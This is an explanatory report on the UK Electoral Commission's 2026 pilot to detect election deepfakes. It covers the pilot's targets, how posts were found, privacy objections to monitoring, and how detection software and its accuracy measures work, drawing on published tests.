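# The UK Electoral Commission's deepfake detection pilot at the May 2026 elections

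## What the pilot was and why it was run

From April to June 2026, the UK Electoral Commission ran a trial system that searched online content for deepfakes about the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Software picked out suspect items and human analysts checked them. The Commission could then warn the candidate, publish a correction, send the item to the police, or ask a social media platform to remove it, though the Commission had no power to make the platform comply.

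*Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026), a UK government case study, uses "deepfake" more broadly, for any fake video, image or audio created with AI. That would include a video of an invented riot with no recognisable person in it. The pilot had a narrower target. The Electoral Commission said in its launch announcement that it would look for faked audio and video that was either meant to mislead people about how the election works or showed candidates saying or doing things they did not. Its examples were a video claiming that a candidate has withdrawn and an audio clip in which a candidate seems to make offensive remarks.

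### The Commission's role

The Commission dates from 2000 and reports to the UK, Scottish and Welsh parliaments. It enforces the law on political donations and campaign spending, issues guidance to parties and candidates, tells the public how to register and vote, and reports on how elections went. Local officials called returning officers run the polls and count the votes.

The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said at a party conference in October 2026 that it concentrates on falsehoods that could undermine the running of the election itself and leaves rival candidates to argue with each other, as Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The Commission would have reason to act, for example, if a video falsely showed a candidate pulling out two days before the vote. It does not judge whether campaign claims are true,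 so voters and journalists have to sort out a leaflet's claim that the other party would close a hospital.

The clip of offensive remarks fits this division less neatly, because a candidate's reputation has little to do with polling arrangements. The Commission probably felt able to include such clips because an analyst can check whether a person really said the words without judging anyone's politics.

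The Commission has little legal basis for acting online. Rangarajan complained in October of having to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 to the campaigns of 2026. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP who sits on the Commons science and technology committee, described to PoliticsHome a "weird grey area" in which the Commission has no real remit online. She added that the Online Safety Act, the main UK law on harmful content, does not cover elections, so the media regulator Ofcom has put its effort elsewhere. Rangarajan told the October panel it was "not obvious" that the Commission was the right body for large-scale social media monitoring, and that others might do it better, provided the Commission could use the results.

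### The elections of 7 May 2026

The Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026) called the May 2026 elections the biggest set since the 2024 general election, with more than 25,000 candidates and 17,000 polling places.

Voters in Scotland elected the Scottish Parliament, using one ballot paper for a constituency member and another for their region. Voters in Wales elected the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, which grew from 60 members to 96. Each of its 16 new constituencies elects six members, and each voter votes for a party's list or an independent candidate. England held local elections for nearly 5,000 council seats, according to Shaw (2026) at the Institute for Government, a think tank. Some English areas also elected a local mayor, but the government had postponed the elections for regional mayors.

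Ministers had planned to delay elections for at least 30 English councils, according to the Institute for Government. Reform UK challenged the delays in court, and by March the elections were back on. Rangarajan told MPs on 11 March that some candidates had not expected to stand and that parties had sped up their selections, as the Speaker's Committee on the Electoral Commission's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. The same day, the Commission approved another £231,000 to make sure voters in the affected areas knew they had a vote.

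Most of the people whom deepfakes might have targeted in the May 2026 elections were council candidates little known outside their own area, and in some places nobody knew who was standing until a few weeks before polling day. A general election, by contrast, centres on a few party leaders who are widely seen and heard.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission's case for the pilot began with advances in AI, which Rangarajan told Eichler (2026), in *Fighting the Fakes*, had recently made convincing deepfakes "dramatically faster, cheaper and more accessible". (Eichler's article carries a note that AI helped to write it, but the launch announcement makes the same point.) The government case study reports that around eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from half a million two years earlier. It gives no source for these figures, and its examples are mostly fraud, impersonation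 of relatives and sexual abuse. The figures cover deepfakes of every kind, so they are little guide to how many concerned British candidates.

The Commission also pointed to deepfakes that had already circulated, and the foreign case it cited most was a video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Rangarajan mentioned UK deepfakes of the Prime Minister, the Mayor of London and sitting MPs. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) names the then Prime Minister Keir Starmer, Sadiq Khan, and the Conservative MP George Freeman, who was the subject of a fake video about a defection to Reform UK.

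In the Commission's view, these incidents had not done serious damage. "A deepfake is yet to meaningfully affect a UK election," Rangarajan said at the launch, "and we are determined to keep it that way." In April 2026 this was a judgement by well-placed people rather than a finding. It may well be right, but the announcement does not define "meaningfully" or offer a measurement. The domestic evidence it cites is a survey after the 2024 general election, in which around a quarter of voters reported seeing or hearing a deepfake. Those reports cannot show whether the material was fake or whether it changed anyone's vote.

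The Commission seems to have known this, because better evidence was one of its aims for the pilot. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, interviewed Commission staff before the May elections for its *Country Profile* of the UK. According to the profile, the pilot aimed to support the detection and analysis of political deepfakes and to gather evidence on how large a threat they pose. Rangarajan also described the pilot to Eichler as a way to build expertise for later elections, in line with a commitment in the Commission's corporate plan to develop its AI capability. By October, Rangarajan was more emphatic, calling an attempt to use deepfakes against the UK "absolutely certain".

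The aims of protecting voters and measuring the threat differ slightly in what they require. A system can protect voters well by catching the few items that could do harm, but to measure the threat it has to search widely and evenly. If that search is thorough, finding almost nothing is as useful for measurement as finding a great deal.

### The Home Office's part

The Commission built the system with the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), an innovation unit within the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, borders and security. ACE's *Annual Review 2025* (2025) describes some of its usual work, including automatic redaction of police documents, detection technology at the border, and a tool to help the Ministry of Justice steer separating families away from court.

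ACE had also worked with the Home Office, several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on a programme to test how well deepfake detection tools work. The programme tested commercial and academic tools on realistic problems such as impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The published list of problems does not include political deepfakes, though impersonation is closely related. At a separate government-funded event hosted by Microsoft, more than 350 participants tried to tell real media from fake under time pressure, and the organisers used the results to assess suppliers.

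International IDEA describes the Commission as small by the standards of UK public bodies and its AI systems as still at an early stage. A partner that already knew the market for detectors could save it months.

The Commission is independent of government, so it was awkward that it relied on a Home Office unit to help monitor political content, some of which would concern ministers' opponents. It therefore matters who decides whether a clip is a deepfake worth acting on. The launch announcement promises review by "a human analyst" without saying who employs that person. According to Ball, Commission staff are meant to do the review, which would keep that decision out of the Home Office.

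### From announcement to results

The Commission's Scottish office announced the plan in January 2026. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising a Guardian article of 8 January, describes a project to look for hoax videos and images for the elections in Scotland and Wales. Officials would alert the police, tell the candidate, inform the public and pressure platforms to remove the material. The Commission was also asking the UK government for takedown powers, which would let it legally order platforms to remove content, but it did not get them in time for the pilot.

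In March the Commission's chair, John Pullinger, told the MPs who examine its budget (the Speaker's Committee) that deepfake detection would be in place before May. He said the Commission was borrowing from the Scottish Parliament, whose monitoring of social media had already led to a conviction over illegal content.

The Commission launched the pilot in mid-April. Eichler (2026) covered the launch in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections* on 16 April, three weeks before polling day. The pilot now included England, and the announcement referred to audio and video but no longer to images. Northern Ireland stayed out because it had no elections on 7 May. The Commission said it would consider how the work might apply to future elections across the UK.

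On polling day, Rangarajan said in an initial assessment that the Commission had "not seen significant deepfakes affecting these elections". Monitoring continued into June to leave time for evaluation.

At the end of May, Cooke (2026) reported in the Independent that findings were at least six months away. Demos, a think tank, urged ministers to move faster and to put protections against deepfakes into the Representation of the People Bill, the elections bill then before Parliament. Some findings came sooner. The Commission reported on the elections in England in September, and *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) summarises its conclusion that the pilot had found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread. The first totals followed in October, when Rangarajan told the conference panel that the system had analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 items, ten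 of which the Commission referred to platforms or the police.

At the end of November, while the bill was still in the House of Lords, several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer reports that ministers refused, saying there is no reliable way to tell what is real online. But a government unit had spent the spring helping the Commission detect deepfakes, using software and human analysts together.

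### How the system worked, step by step

International IDEA's profile describes three planned components: a tool for monitoring social media, a detector (software that estimates whether media was made or altered with AI), and a store for evidence. The sequence below is based on that profile, the launch announcement and Rangarajan's interviews.

1. The system collects posts from online platforms. The monitoring tool had further jobs in the plan, such as tracing recurring stories, spotting groups of accounts that push the same material, and gauging the effect on public feeling about the campaign. If the system never collects a post, no later step can find it.

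2. The detector gives each item a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely it is to be fake. Items that score above a set threshold go to a human analyst as flagged items. A low threshold produces more false positives, which are flagged items that turn out not to be deepfakes. A high threshold produces more misses, the deepfakes that nobody flags.

3. An analyst reviews every flagged item before the Commission does anything about it. Eichler points out what is at stake here: if the Commission wrongly called a genuine clip a deepfake, the mistake would itself mislead voters.

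4. The Commission responds. It can alert the candidate or party, correct a false claim in public, make a referral to the police or another body, or send a platform a removal request, which the platform may refuse. Rangarajan's aim, as of October, is to reach the candidate within three hours of the first post.

5. The Commission evaluates. Flagged items and their metadata go into what International IDEA calls an "evidence locker", which can support a police case and also feeds the reports that the Commission must by law write after elections.

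The profile describes plans made before the elections, and the finished system may have differed. Rangarajan's October description of the pilot covers the automated analysis, the human check and the referrals, but does not mention tracing stories or coordinated accounts.

### Gaps in the public record

The Commission does not appear to have published a separate evaluation of the pilot as of early December 2026. Its launch announcement does not name a software supplier or any platforms, or give a cost. At the March budget hearing, MPs heard precise sums for the reinstated elections and for a new political finance database, but nobody asked what deepfake detection would cost and no witness gave a figure.

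The missing details limit what outsiders can conclude from the results. Three million posts from one open platform would be a different sample from three million spread across six, and neither would be much help in judging what circulated in private messaging groups. Without the detector's name, nobody can look up how it performs in independent tests. A count of 147 flagged items could mean that few deepfakes circulated or that the threshold for flagging was high.

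## Choosing what to look for and where to look

Before any software could score a clip, the Commission had to decide what kinds of content mattered and which parts of the internet to search. It has published a couple of sentences about what it looked for and almost nothing about where.

### The two targets

The pilot targeted falsehoods about the electoral process and fakes of candidates. The Electoral Commission did not define "the electoral process" in its announcement, but the term presumably covers voting dates, polling places, identification rules and the list of candidates.

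The Irish video of Catherine Connolly falls under both. According to Ball, the fake Connolly announced that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing, and the video urged her supporters not to vote. Rangarajan thought a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes".

Falsehoods about the electoral process are a practical target for a regulator. It can check official records to see whether a candidate has withdrawn, without weighing opinions. The harm is also hard to repair, because a voter who stays at home on polling day cannot vote the day after. Disputed campaign claims are different, because a rival can answer them and people may reasonably disagree about who is right.

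The Commission also has to protect its own reputation. It regulates parties' finances, and if it ruled on the honesty of their leaflets too, the side it ruled against would soon call it partisan. Ball does not report Rangarajan giving that reason, but the Commission has almost certainly considered it.

### Sorting some examples

The Commission does not appear to have published the guidance its analysts used. The table applies the wording of the launch announcement to six kinds of content.

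| Example | Within the targets? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of a candidate withdrawing | Yes | It is false about who is standing and puts words in a candidate's mouth |
| Cloned voice making a racist remark | Yes, if the voice is a candidate's | The Commission gave offensive remarks as an example |
| Obvious satire | Unclear | It depicts the candidate falsely, but nobody is meant to believe it |
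| A party's own AI-made advert | Depends who is in it | An invented speech by an opponent counts, but an invented street scene does not |
| Real clip with a false caption | No | The audio and video are genuine |
| Misleading bar chart | No | It is a campaign claim and shows no person |

Whether the pilot covered a cloned voice depended largely on whether the voice was a candidate's. *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (Monaghan, 2026) describes an AI-generated video in which a Scottish Labour councillor seemed to make inflammatory comments about refugees. Scotland held no council elections in May 2026, so the pilot would not have covered a clip like that unless the councillor was also standing for the Scottish Parliament.

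The same is true of most national figures. In polling that Cooke reported at the end of May, more people said they had seen deepfakes of the leaders of Labour and Reform UK than of any other politicians, and neither leader was standing on 7 May. A fake of a party leader could sway more council votes than a fake of any council candidate. The system may well have searched for leaders anyway, since Rangarajan cited deepfakes of the Prime Minister as a reason for the pilot, but the Commission has not said so.

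Satire is difficult because the same file can be harmless in one post and misleading in another. A comedian's parody is plainly a joke on the comedian's own page, but viewers may take it as real if someone crops out the comedian's name and reposts it the night before the vote with the caption "leaked". A detector would probably give both copies much the same confidence score, so the analyst has to judge the whole post, including the caption and who shared it.

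Just before polling day, the fact-checking charity Full Fact collected several other awkward cases from the 2026 campaign in *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026). An independent candidate in Glasgow Southside shared two AI-generated videos that seemed to show him meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a school. He had labelled them "illustrative" and told Full Fact that the events were "not real". Taken literally, the videos show a candidate doing things he did not do. But the Commission's main response to a deepfake is to warn the candidate, which doesn't help if the candidate made the deepfake himself.

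Full Fact also found an AI-made video, which someone was passing off as real, of people in the street saying they would vote for Reform or Restore. It was about the election but didn't show a candidate or misstate how the election worked. This is probably the clearest gap in the pilot's targets. A fake image of the Reform MP Sarah Pochin would also have been hard to fit into those targets, because it was a still picture of a sitting MP.

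A search for deepfakes also excludes false captions and bar charts, which are a much larger category. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of images and other media attached to fact-checked claims, found that most still used simple methods in November 2023, above all showing real material in a false context. AI's share has grown since then. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated content is now nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so a search for deepfakes would miss the other three-quarters or more.

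Full Fact's biggest investigation of the 2026 campaign, into bar charts, found more than a dozen local leaflets whose claims about how people were likely to vote were misleading, unsourced or poorly supported. The charity had seen the same pattern in 2024, and told Parliament that traditional spin and false stories on social media had shaped that campaign more than sophisticated deepfakes. The pilot therefore covered a small part of what misleads voters. That choice is defensible given the Commission's remit, but a low count of deepfakes does not show that a campaign was honest.

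### Sorting by harm instead

Full Fact and the University of Westminster have tried a different way of deciding which misinformation matters. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assesses 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It assesses whether each piece left people with a substantially false understanding or was only narrowly inaccurate, and whether it could cause or contribute to a specific harm.

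Of the 112 items, 94 were substantially false or misleading. Only 46 had a real potential for harm, and the other 66 had little or none. The researchers grouped the possible harms into eight fields:

- serious unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams
- damage to individual or public health
- people's dealings with the police and the justice system
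- attitudes to climate that affect policy
- susceptibility to harmful conspiracy theories
- social and political attitudes that influence events

Elections do not have a field of their own and would mostly come under political attitudes.

The researchers call their set of examples a snapshot, so the 41% with harmful potential is no guide to AI content in general. That potential is also their judgement rather than a measured effect. Still, the exercise shows that little can be inferred about content from the fact that it is AI-made. The researchers counted 39 possible outcomes that could affect much or all of society and one in which abuse could harm a specific individual, whereas the pilot concentrated on fakes of individual candidates. A system built around Full Fact's classification would have focused more on fake riots and fake voters.

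### Finding the posts

Ball says the software analyses posts as they appear, but the Commission has not explained how it selected them. Monitoring teams elsewhere generally search by name, keyword or account, and often combine these.

A name search looks for posts that mention a candidate. If the name is common, such as John Davies, the search also returns posts about other people. It misses posts that don't name the candidate, such as a video captioned "Listen to what he really thinks". Software can transcribe the speech in a video and search that too, but this takes more computing and still fails if nobody in the clip says the name.

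Keywords work better for falsehoods about the voting process, because phrases such as "polling station closed" appear whoever the target is. But keyword searches also return a lot of ordinary conversation, and English keywords will miss posts in Welsh.

The simplest method is to follow a list of accounts. In the 2026 campaign, Full Fact ran its AI tools over the social media accounts of many candidates listed by Democracy Club. The tools picked up a wrong statistic on youth unemployment from a Plaid Cymru candidate for the Senedd, which the party deleted after the fact check. The method suits claims that candidates make themselves, but a hostile deepfake is more likely to come from an account that isn't on the list.

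Another way to choose is by popularity. In *FACT*, a training handout, Marsh (2020) advises government communicators to monitor news sites and public posts constantly, then measure how many people are engaging with a false story before deciding whether to respond. This keeps the workload down, but waiting for a clip to gather an audience uses up some of the three hours within which Rangarajan wants candidates to know about it.

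All of this monitoring depends on what the platforms allow. A platform can charge for access to its data or provide it free, cap the number of posts, leave out the video files, or change the terms mid-campaign. In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) urged ministers to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to secure timely access for independent researchers, including accredited fact checkers. The Commission has not said what access it had or whether it paid for it.

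### What the search could not reach

Even good access normally covers only public posts. On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, only the people in a conversation can read the messages. Members of a closed Facebook group can see its posts, but an official who joined under a pretext to watch them would be spying on people talking about politics. The nearest government equivalent of the pilot is at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose privacy notice, *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023), states that officials do not collect or review anything that is not on a public page.

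Many apps let users post clips that disappear after a day, and live streams may leave no recording. Software has to copy this material while it is available, or analysts will have nothing to check.

These gaps matter more for council elections than for national ones because much local campaigning happens in residents' groups and village chats. With more than 25,000 candidates, three million posts also average only about 120 per candidate over the whole pilot. The figure for a typical council candidate must be far lower, since well-known politicians attract most of the discussion. The posts are a large sample of national debate but could include almost nothing about a particular ward.

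Little-known candidates are harder to protect for other reasons too. Few voters know their voices, and there may be hardly any genuine recordings to compare with a suspect clip. A council candidate may not even have a local paper to point out a fake, whereas a party leader has a press office and dozens of journalists ready to do so. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, warned in PoliticsHome that misinformation could do damage faster where no local news organisation can challenge it.

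The usual way to find clips in closed spaces is through reports from people who see them. Full Fact ran a tip line during the campaign, and readers used it to send in local claims about council tax. Tips can reveal what is circulating in private groups without surveillance, but only if a member is suspicious enough to send one.

### Bias in platform algorithms

A search for fake clips also misses manipulation that uses only genuine posts. At the October conference, Rangarajan described a platform that changes its recommendations during an election, without warning, so that users see more posts from neighbours who hold one political view and fewer from those who hold another. Those users would conclude that local opinion had shifted. Rangarajan said "we think we have detected" this algorithmic bias "to some extent already", and added that UK law offered no remedy.

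This is a serious allegation, and Rangarajan named no platform and described no evidence. Such a bias is hard to show. Researchers could run test accounts and compare what they are shown before and during a campaign, but an algorithm's output also changes when users' interests change, as they do before any election. Only the platform holds the records that would distinguish bias from a change in users' interests. The pilot's detector could not have helped, since it examined posts one at a time. If the system found its posts through a platform's own search or recommendations, a bias in those would also have skewed the sample.

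### Objections to monitoring political speech

The Commission's software scanned millions of posts to find a handful of fakes, and many of those posts presumably contained political opinions. British campaigners have objected to this kind of monitoring for years, mainly when it was done by government units that predate the pilot.

The most detailed example is in Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023). The civil liberties group used freedom of information requests, and files that public figures had obtained about themselves, to study the units that tracked misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. It found that the units had recorded criticism of the government by the then opposition leader Keir Starmer, the Conservative MP David Davis, and several journalists and academics. A contractor to the Counter Disinformation Unit flagged a post by a vaccine researcher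 who had argued that mass vaccination of children carried risks. The Law Gazette noted that the units had also flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, called this "mission creep", meaning that tools built to counter dangerous falsehoods had ended up tracking ordinary dissent. It also raises a privacy objection, because the state was keeping records of what named people thought, and people who suspect such records exist may say less.

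The government replied in its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* that the CDU used only public material, had never monitored individuals and did not monitor political debate. Officials referred a post to a platform only if it posed a risk to public health, safety or national security and seemed to break the platform's own rules. The platform then decided what to do. Officials did not refer posts by journalists, politicians or parties.

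Within days, the campaign group Big Brother Watch published a line-by-line rebuttal, *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). One of the unit's disinformation reports had included a tweet that merely shared a petition on Parliament's website. Twitter had found that only 42% of the posts the CDU reported broke its rules. Big Brother Watch has the stronger case on whether the unit monitored political debate, because the petition's inclusion is hard to explain otherwise. The government's position on referrals held up better, because the rebuttal gives no example of the CDU reporting a politician's or journalist's post to a platform.

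The contracts for monitoring software drew similar complaints. ITPro's *UK gov hired Vote Leave AI firm to analyse Brits' tweets* covers a pandemic contract under which the company Faculty analysed social media data for the housing ministry. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the contract "effectively AI-powered mass political surveillance". Faculty also worked on DSIT's Counter-Disinformation Data Platform. Officials could switch the platform's focus from national security to "any priority area", according to a document that Big Brother Watch obtained and the Free Speech Union, another campaign group, quoted. When a member of the public asked for the platform's founding papers, officials withheld two of them in full, arguing in DSIT's *Response* (2024) that hostile actors could use the details to refine their methods. That risk may be real, but withholding the papers leaves outsiders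 unable to check what the platform is for.

As a safeguard, internal rules published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) told government analysts to study themes and narratives rather than private individuals, and to share their reports only with named colleagues who needed them. DSIT usually deletes personal data within three months and makes no automated decisions about people, though it accepts that it may collect political opinions incidentally. Pressure may also have led the government to send fewer reports to platforms. According to Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed*, the number fell by 95% after the 2023 investigation, although the end of the pandemic would have reduced it anyway.

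The Commission's pilot meets some of these objections. The Commission answers to parliaments rather than ministers, and the pilot had narrow targets, which never included criticism of a candidate in the speaker's own voice. In other ways the pilot is more open to objection than the CDU was. It had to search for named people, not just themes, because it was looking for fakes of candidates. The plans that International IDEA described before the election also included gauging public feeling about the campaign, which sounds close to the "sentiment analysis" for which Big Brother Watch criticised the Army's 77th Brigade. There is no sign that the pilot did this.

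The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, says in *Synthetic media and its identification and detection* that detection software that processes personal information must comply with data protection law. In its launch announcement, the Commission gives no retention period and does not explain what happens to the millions of posts that the software did not flag. A short privacy notice like DSIT's would be easy to publish and would address much of this concern.

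The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, wrote in October that overreacting to disinformation might be a greater threat than disinformation itself. It also stressed people's right to make up their own minds. That argument is a weak objection to the core of the pilot, because a fake withdrawal notice gives voters nothing to make up their minds about. It would be a stronger objection if the pilot later expanded to cover satire, captions or campaign claims.

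### Who should do the monitoring

Rangarajan expressed doubt about whether the Commission should run large-scale monitoring when asked about attacks on bodies that protect elections. Rangarajan said the Commission faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyberattacks a month and the country needs "a much more sovereign capability". Australia's election regulator, Jeff Pope, took a similar position the same month. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that Pope warned AI was making democracy harder to protect but did not think the regulator was responsible for fixing the whole problem.

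It is less clear who else would take it on. Ofcom has the expertise, but Parliament removed the regulator's proposed powers over legal but harmful content from the Online Safety Bill in 2022. Ofcom's advisory committee describes its remaining role in disinformation as narrow. The CDU, now called the National Security Online Information Team, already has monitoring software, but it answers to ministers, whose own party is on the ballot. Big Brother Watch's *Whitehall’s disinformation squad to use AI to identify “problematic” social media posts* (2025) shows how little the unit's critics trust it.

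Full Fact proposes a new statutory body, an Information Resilience Unit, because no single institution is now responsible for the whole system. The unit would coordinate responses to information threats, run stress tests and review incidents. Full Fact also wants stronger powers for the Commission. Someone would still need to collect the posts, because the proposal deals mainly with coordination.

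Independent researchers could do that if platforms had to give them data, which would keep the state from reading people's posts in bulk. But researchers have no duty to phone a council candidate on a Sunday evening, and few could promise to do so within three hours. It might work better for an independent public body to collect and score the material for several users, while the Commission's analysts decide what counts as an electoral deepfake. That would meet Rangarajan's condition that the Commission be able to use the results, and the Commission, a small regulator, would not have to build a large surveillance system that it needs for only a few weeks a year.

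## Scoring audio and video with detection software

Once the pilot's system had collected a post, a detector gave any audio or video in it a confidence score. Eichler called the tools that produced these scores "AI-supported", but the Commission does not appear to have named them or published their accuracy. Outsiders can only look at tests of other detectors, where results range from very good to worse than guessing.

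Software does the first sort partly because three million posts are too many to check by hand, and partly because people are poor at the task. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults did only slightly better than chance, at 54%, on images from models released since 2025. For early versions of the image generator Midjourney, the figure was about 71%.

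### From clip to confidence score

A detector first splits the clip into pieces. A minute of video contains about 1,500 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so many detectors score only a sample. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) took ten random frames from each video for *Fit for Purpose?*, their test of detectors on political deepfakes. Audio detectors often work on segments of about four seconds.

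Next, a neural network converts each piece into a list of numbers, known as features. A frame's features describe properties such as texture, edges and lighting. For sound, the network works from the raw waveform or from a chart of how much energy the recording has at each pitch over time. Most features are learned from large collections of images or recordings, not chosen by engineers, and often nobody can say what a particular number stands for.

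A classifier then turns the features into a score. In the simplest design, it multiplies each feature (f) by a weight (w), adds up the results and adds a constant (b):

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

Developers set the weights by training a program on many clips that they have already labelled real or fake. The program adjusts the weights until fakes tend to score high and real clips low. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the total, s, into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88.

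Finally, the software combines the pieces into one result for the clip. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for political video that averages the features of 11 frames and scores the average. Other detectors score each piece and take either the average or the highest score.

The choice between averaging the segment scores and taking the highest matters when only part of a clip is fake. Suppose a 40-second recording has ten segments. Nine are genuine and score 0.1 each, and one is doctored and scores 0.95. The average is 0.185, which would probably escape notice. Taking the highest score catches the edit, but a single odd segment, perhaps a cough or a slammed door, can also push a genuine recording over the threshold.

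*Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of scoring whole recordings, using Brazilian political speech. One detector normally processes only the first four seconds of a recording, and in that mode it caught 26% of recordings in which software had regenerated a quarter of the words. It caught 76% when the researchers ran it across the whole recording and took the highest score.

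The confidence score mainly ranks items by how suspicious they are. The share of high-scoring items that are fake also depends on how rare deepfakes are among the posts, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such items are fake.

### What each kind of fake leaves behind

Voice cloning comes in two main forms. Text-to-speech software reads out a script in the target's voice, while voice conversion takes a recording of someone else and replaces the voice with the target's, keeping the words and timing. Either can leave unnatural pitch, odd breathing or background noise that doesn't match the supposed room. The best of the three detectors that Gris and colleagues tested caught 99.9% of converted voices and 82% of text-to-speech clips, but at the same setting it also classified 42% of genuine speech as fake.

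Small edits to a real speech were much harder to detect. The researchers had an AI model choose the smallest change that would alter a politician's meaning, such as "approved" to "rejected", and regenerated only those words. The detector caught 9% of these clips, and only 16% when it covered the whole recording. For politicians who speak in a parliament or council chamber, comparing the clip with the official recording would work far better.

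**Face swaps** put one person's face on another person's body in real footage. They leave traces around the edge of the face, in mismatched skin or lighting, and in flicker from frame to frame. Detectors built for these fakes tend to assume that either every face in a video is fake or none is. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces.

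**Lip-sync edits** keep genuine footage of the person and alter only the mouth to fit new words. Most of each frame is real, so the evidence of editing is in the mouth area and its timing, such as whether the lips close on a "b" or a "p". Ordinary dubbed videos also have mismatched lips, although their pictures are unaltered, and even the trained staff who labelled clips for Chandra and colleagues sometimes confused the two. A lip-sync fake usually needs a cloned voice as well, which an audio detector may catch.

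**Fully generated video** contains no original footage, so there is no join around the face to find. A detector has to look for faults across the whole picture, such as textures that drift or objects that change shape as they move. Two of the older detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21% less accurate on video that seemed to come from such generators. Retraining on data that included similar clips reduced the gap to about 5%. Some commercial tools can't check every fully generated video. Incode, which makes identity-checking software, rejects files in which it finds no face or only a very small one.

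A system that looks for all four kinds of fake probably needs several detectors. Eichler's use of the plural "tools" would fit that, but the Commission has not said which kinds its software could recognise.

### Moving the threshold

Testers use two rates to describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags.

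Both rates depend on the threshold. In an example with nine clips, the four fakes score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and the five genuine clips score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Fakes flagged | True positive rate | Genuine clips flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

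No threshold catches every fake without also flagging a genuine clip. The operator has to decide which mistake is worse.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip. The nine clips make 20 such pairs, and the fake scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score genuine clips higher than fakes.

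A tool with a good AUC can still miss most fakes if its threshold is set badly. Of the three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tried on video, Hive Moderation had the best AUC, 0.78, but it missed 66% of the fakes at the threshold they used. A lower threshold would have caught more, but a buyer who doesn't know which clips are fake can't easily find the right setting.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items that a detector gets right, can mislead even more. One detector in the Brazilian study was 91% accurate even though it classified 95% of genuine speech as fake. It scored well because it labelled almost everything fake and about 95% of the test clips were fake. Almost all posts about an election are genuine, so a detector that never flagged anything would be almost perfectly accurate but would miss every fake.

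### From the laboratory to real posts

Deepfake-Eval-2024 found that detectors did much worse on material from social media than on fakes made by researchers, on which developers had reported near-perfect results for years. Chandra and colleagues gathered material that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. It came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The AUC of freely available detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on their original test sets. One audio detector's AUC fell from 1.00, a perfect score, to 0.43, which is worse than chance.

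Commercial tools did better, with top accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. But people tended to submit clips they could not judge for themselves, so the collection was harder to classify than an ordinary sample of posts. All the commercial tools date from December 2024 or earlier, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

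Lin and colleagues tested newer tools on material closer to the Commission's concern. They used political images and videos that had circulated between 2018 and September 2025, mostly in the United States, and that fact-checkers or news organisations had confirmed as real or fake. The best commercial tools were good at images but not at video. The weakness on video matters for the pilot because its launch announcement covered video and audio but not images. Several suppliers advertised accuracy above 98%, but four of the tools tested scored below 65%.

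For the two studies from 2026, researchers used recent generators to make their own fakes in political settings. Gris and colleagues took 2,000 genuine clips of 40 members of Brazil's lower house and made 36,000 fakes from them. Cakiroglu and colleagues generated 10,800 videos of invented politicians and compared them with 2,632 real clips from sources such as the US Senate and the Kremlin.

| Test | Media | Best AUC, existing research detectors | Best AUC, commercial tools |
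|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | 45 hours of video in circulation | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Chandra and colleagues | 56.5 hours of audio in circulation | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Lin and colleagues | 232 political images in circulation | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Lin and colleagues | 173 political videos in circulation | 0.74 | 0.78 |
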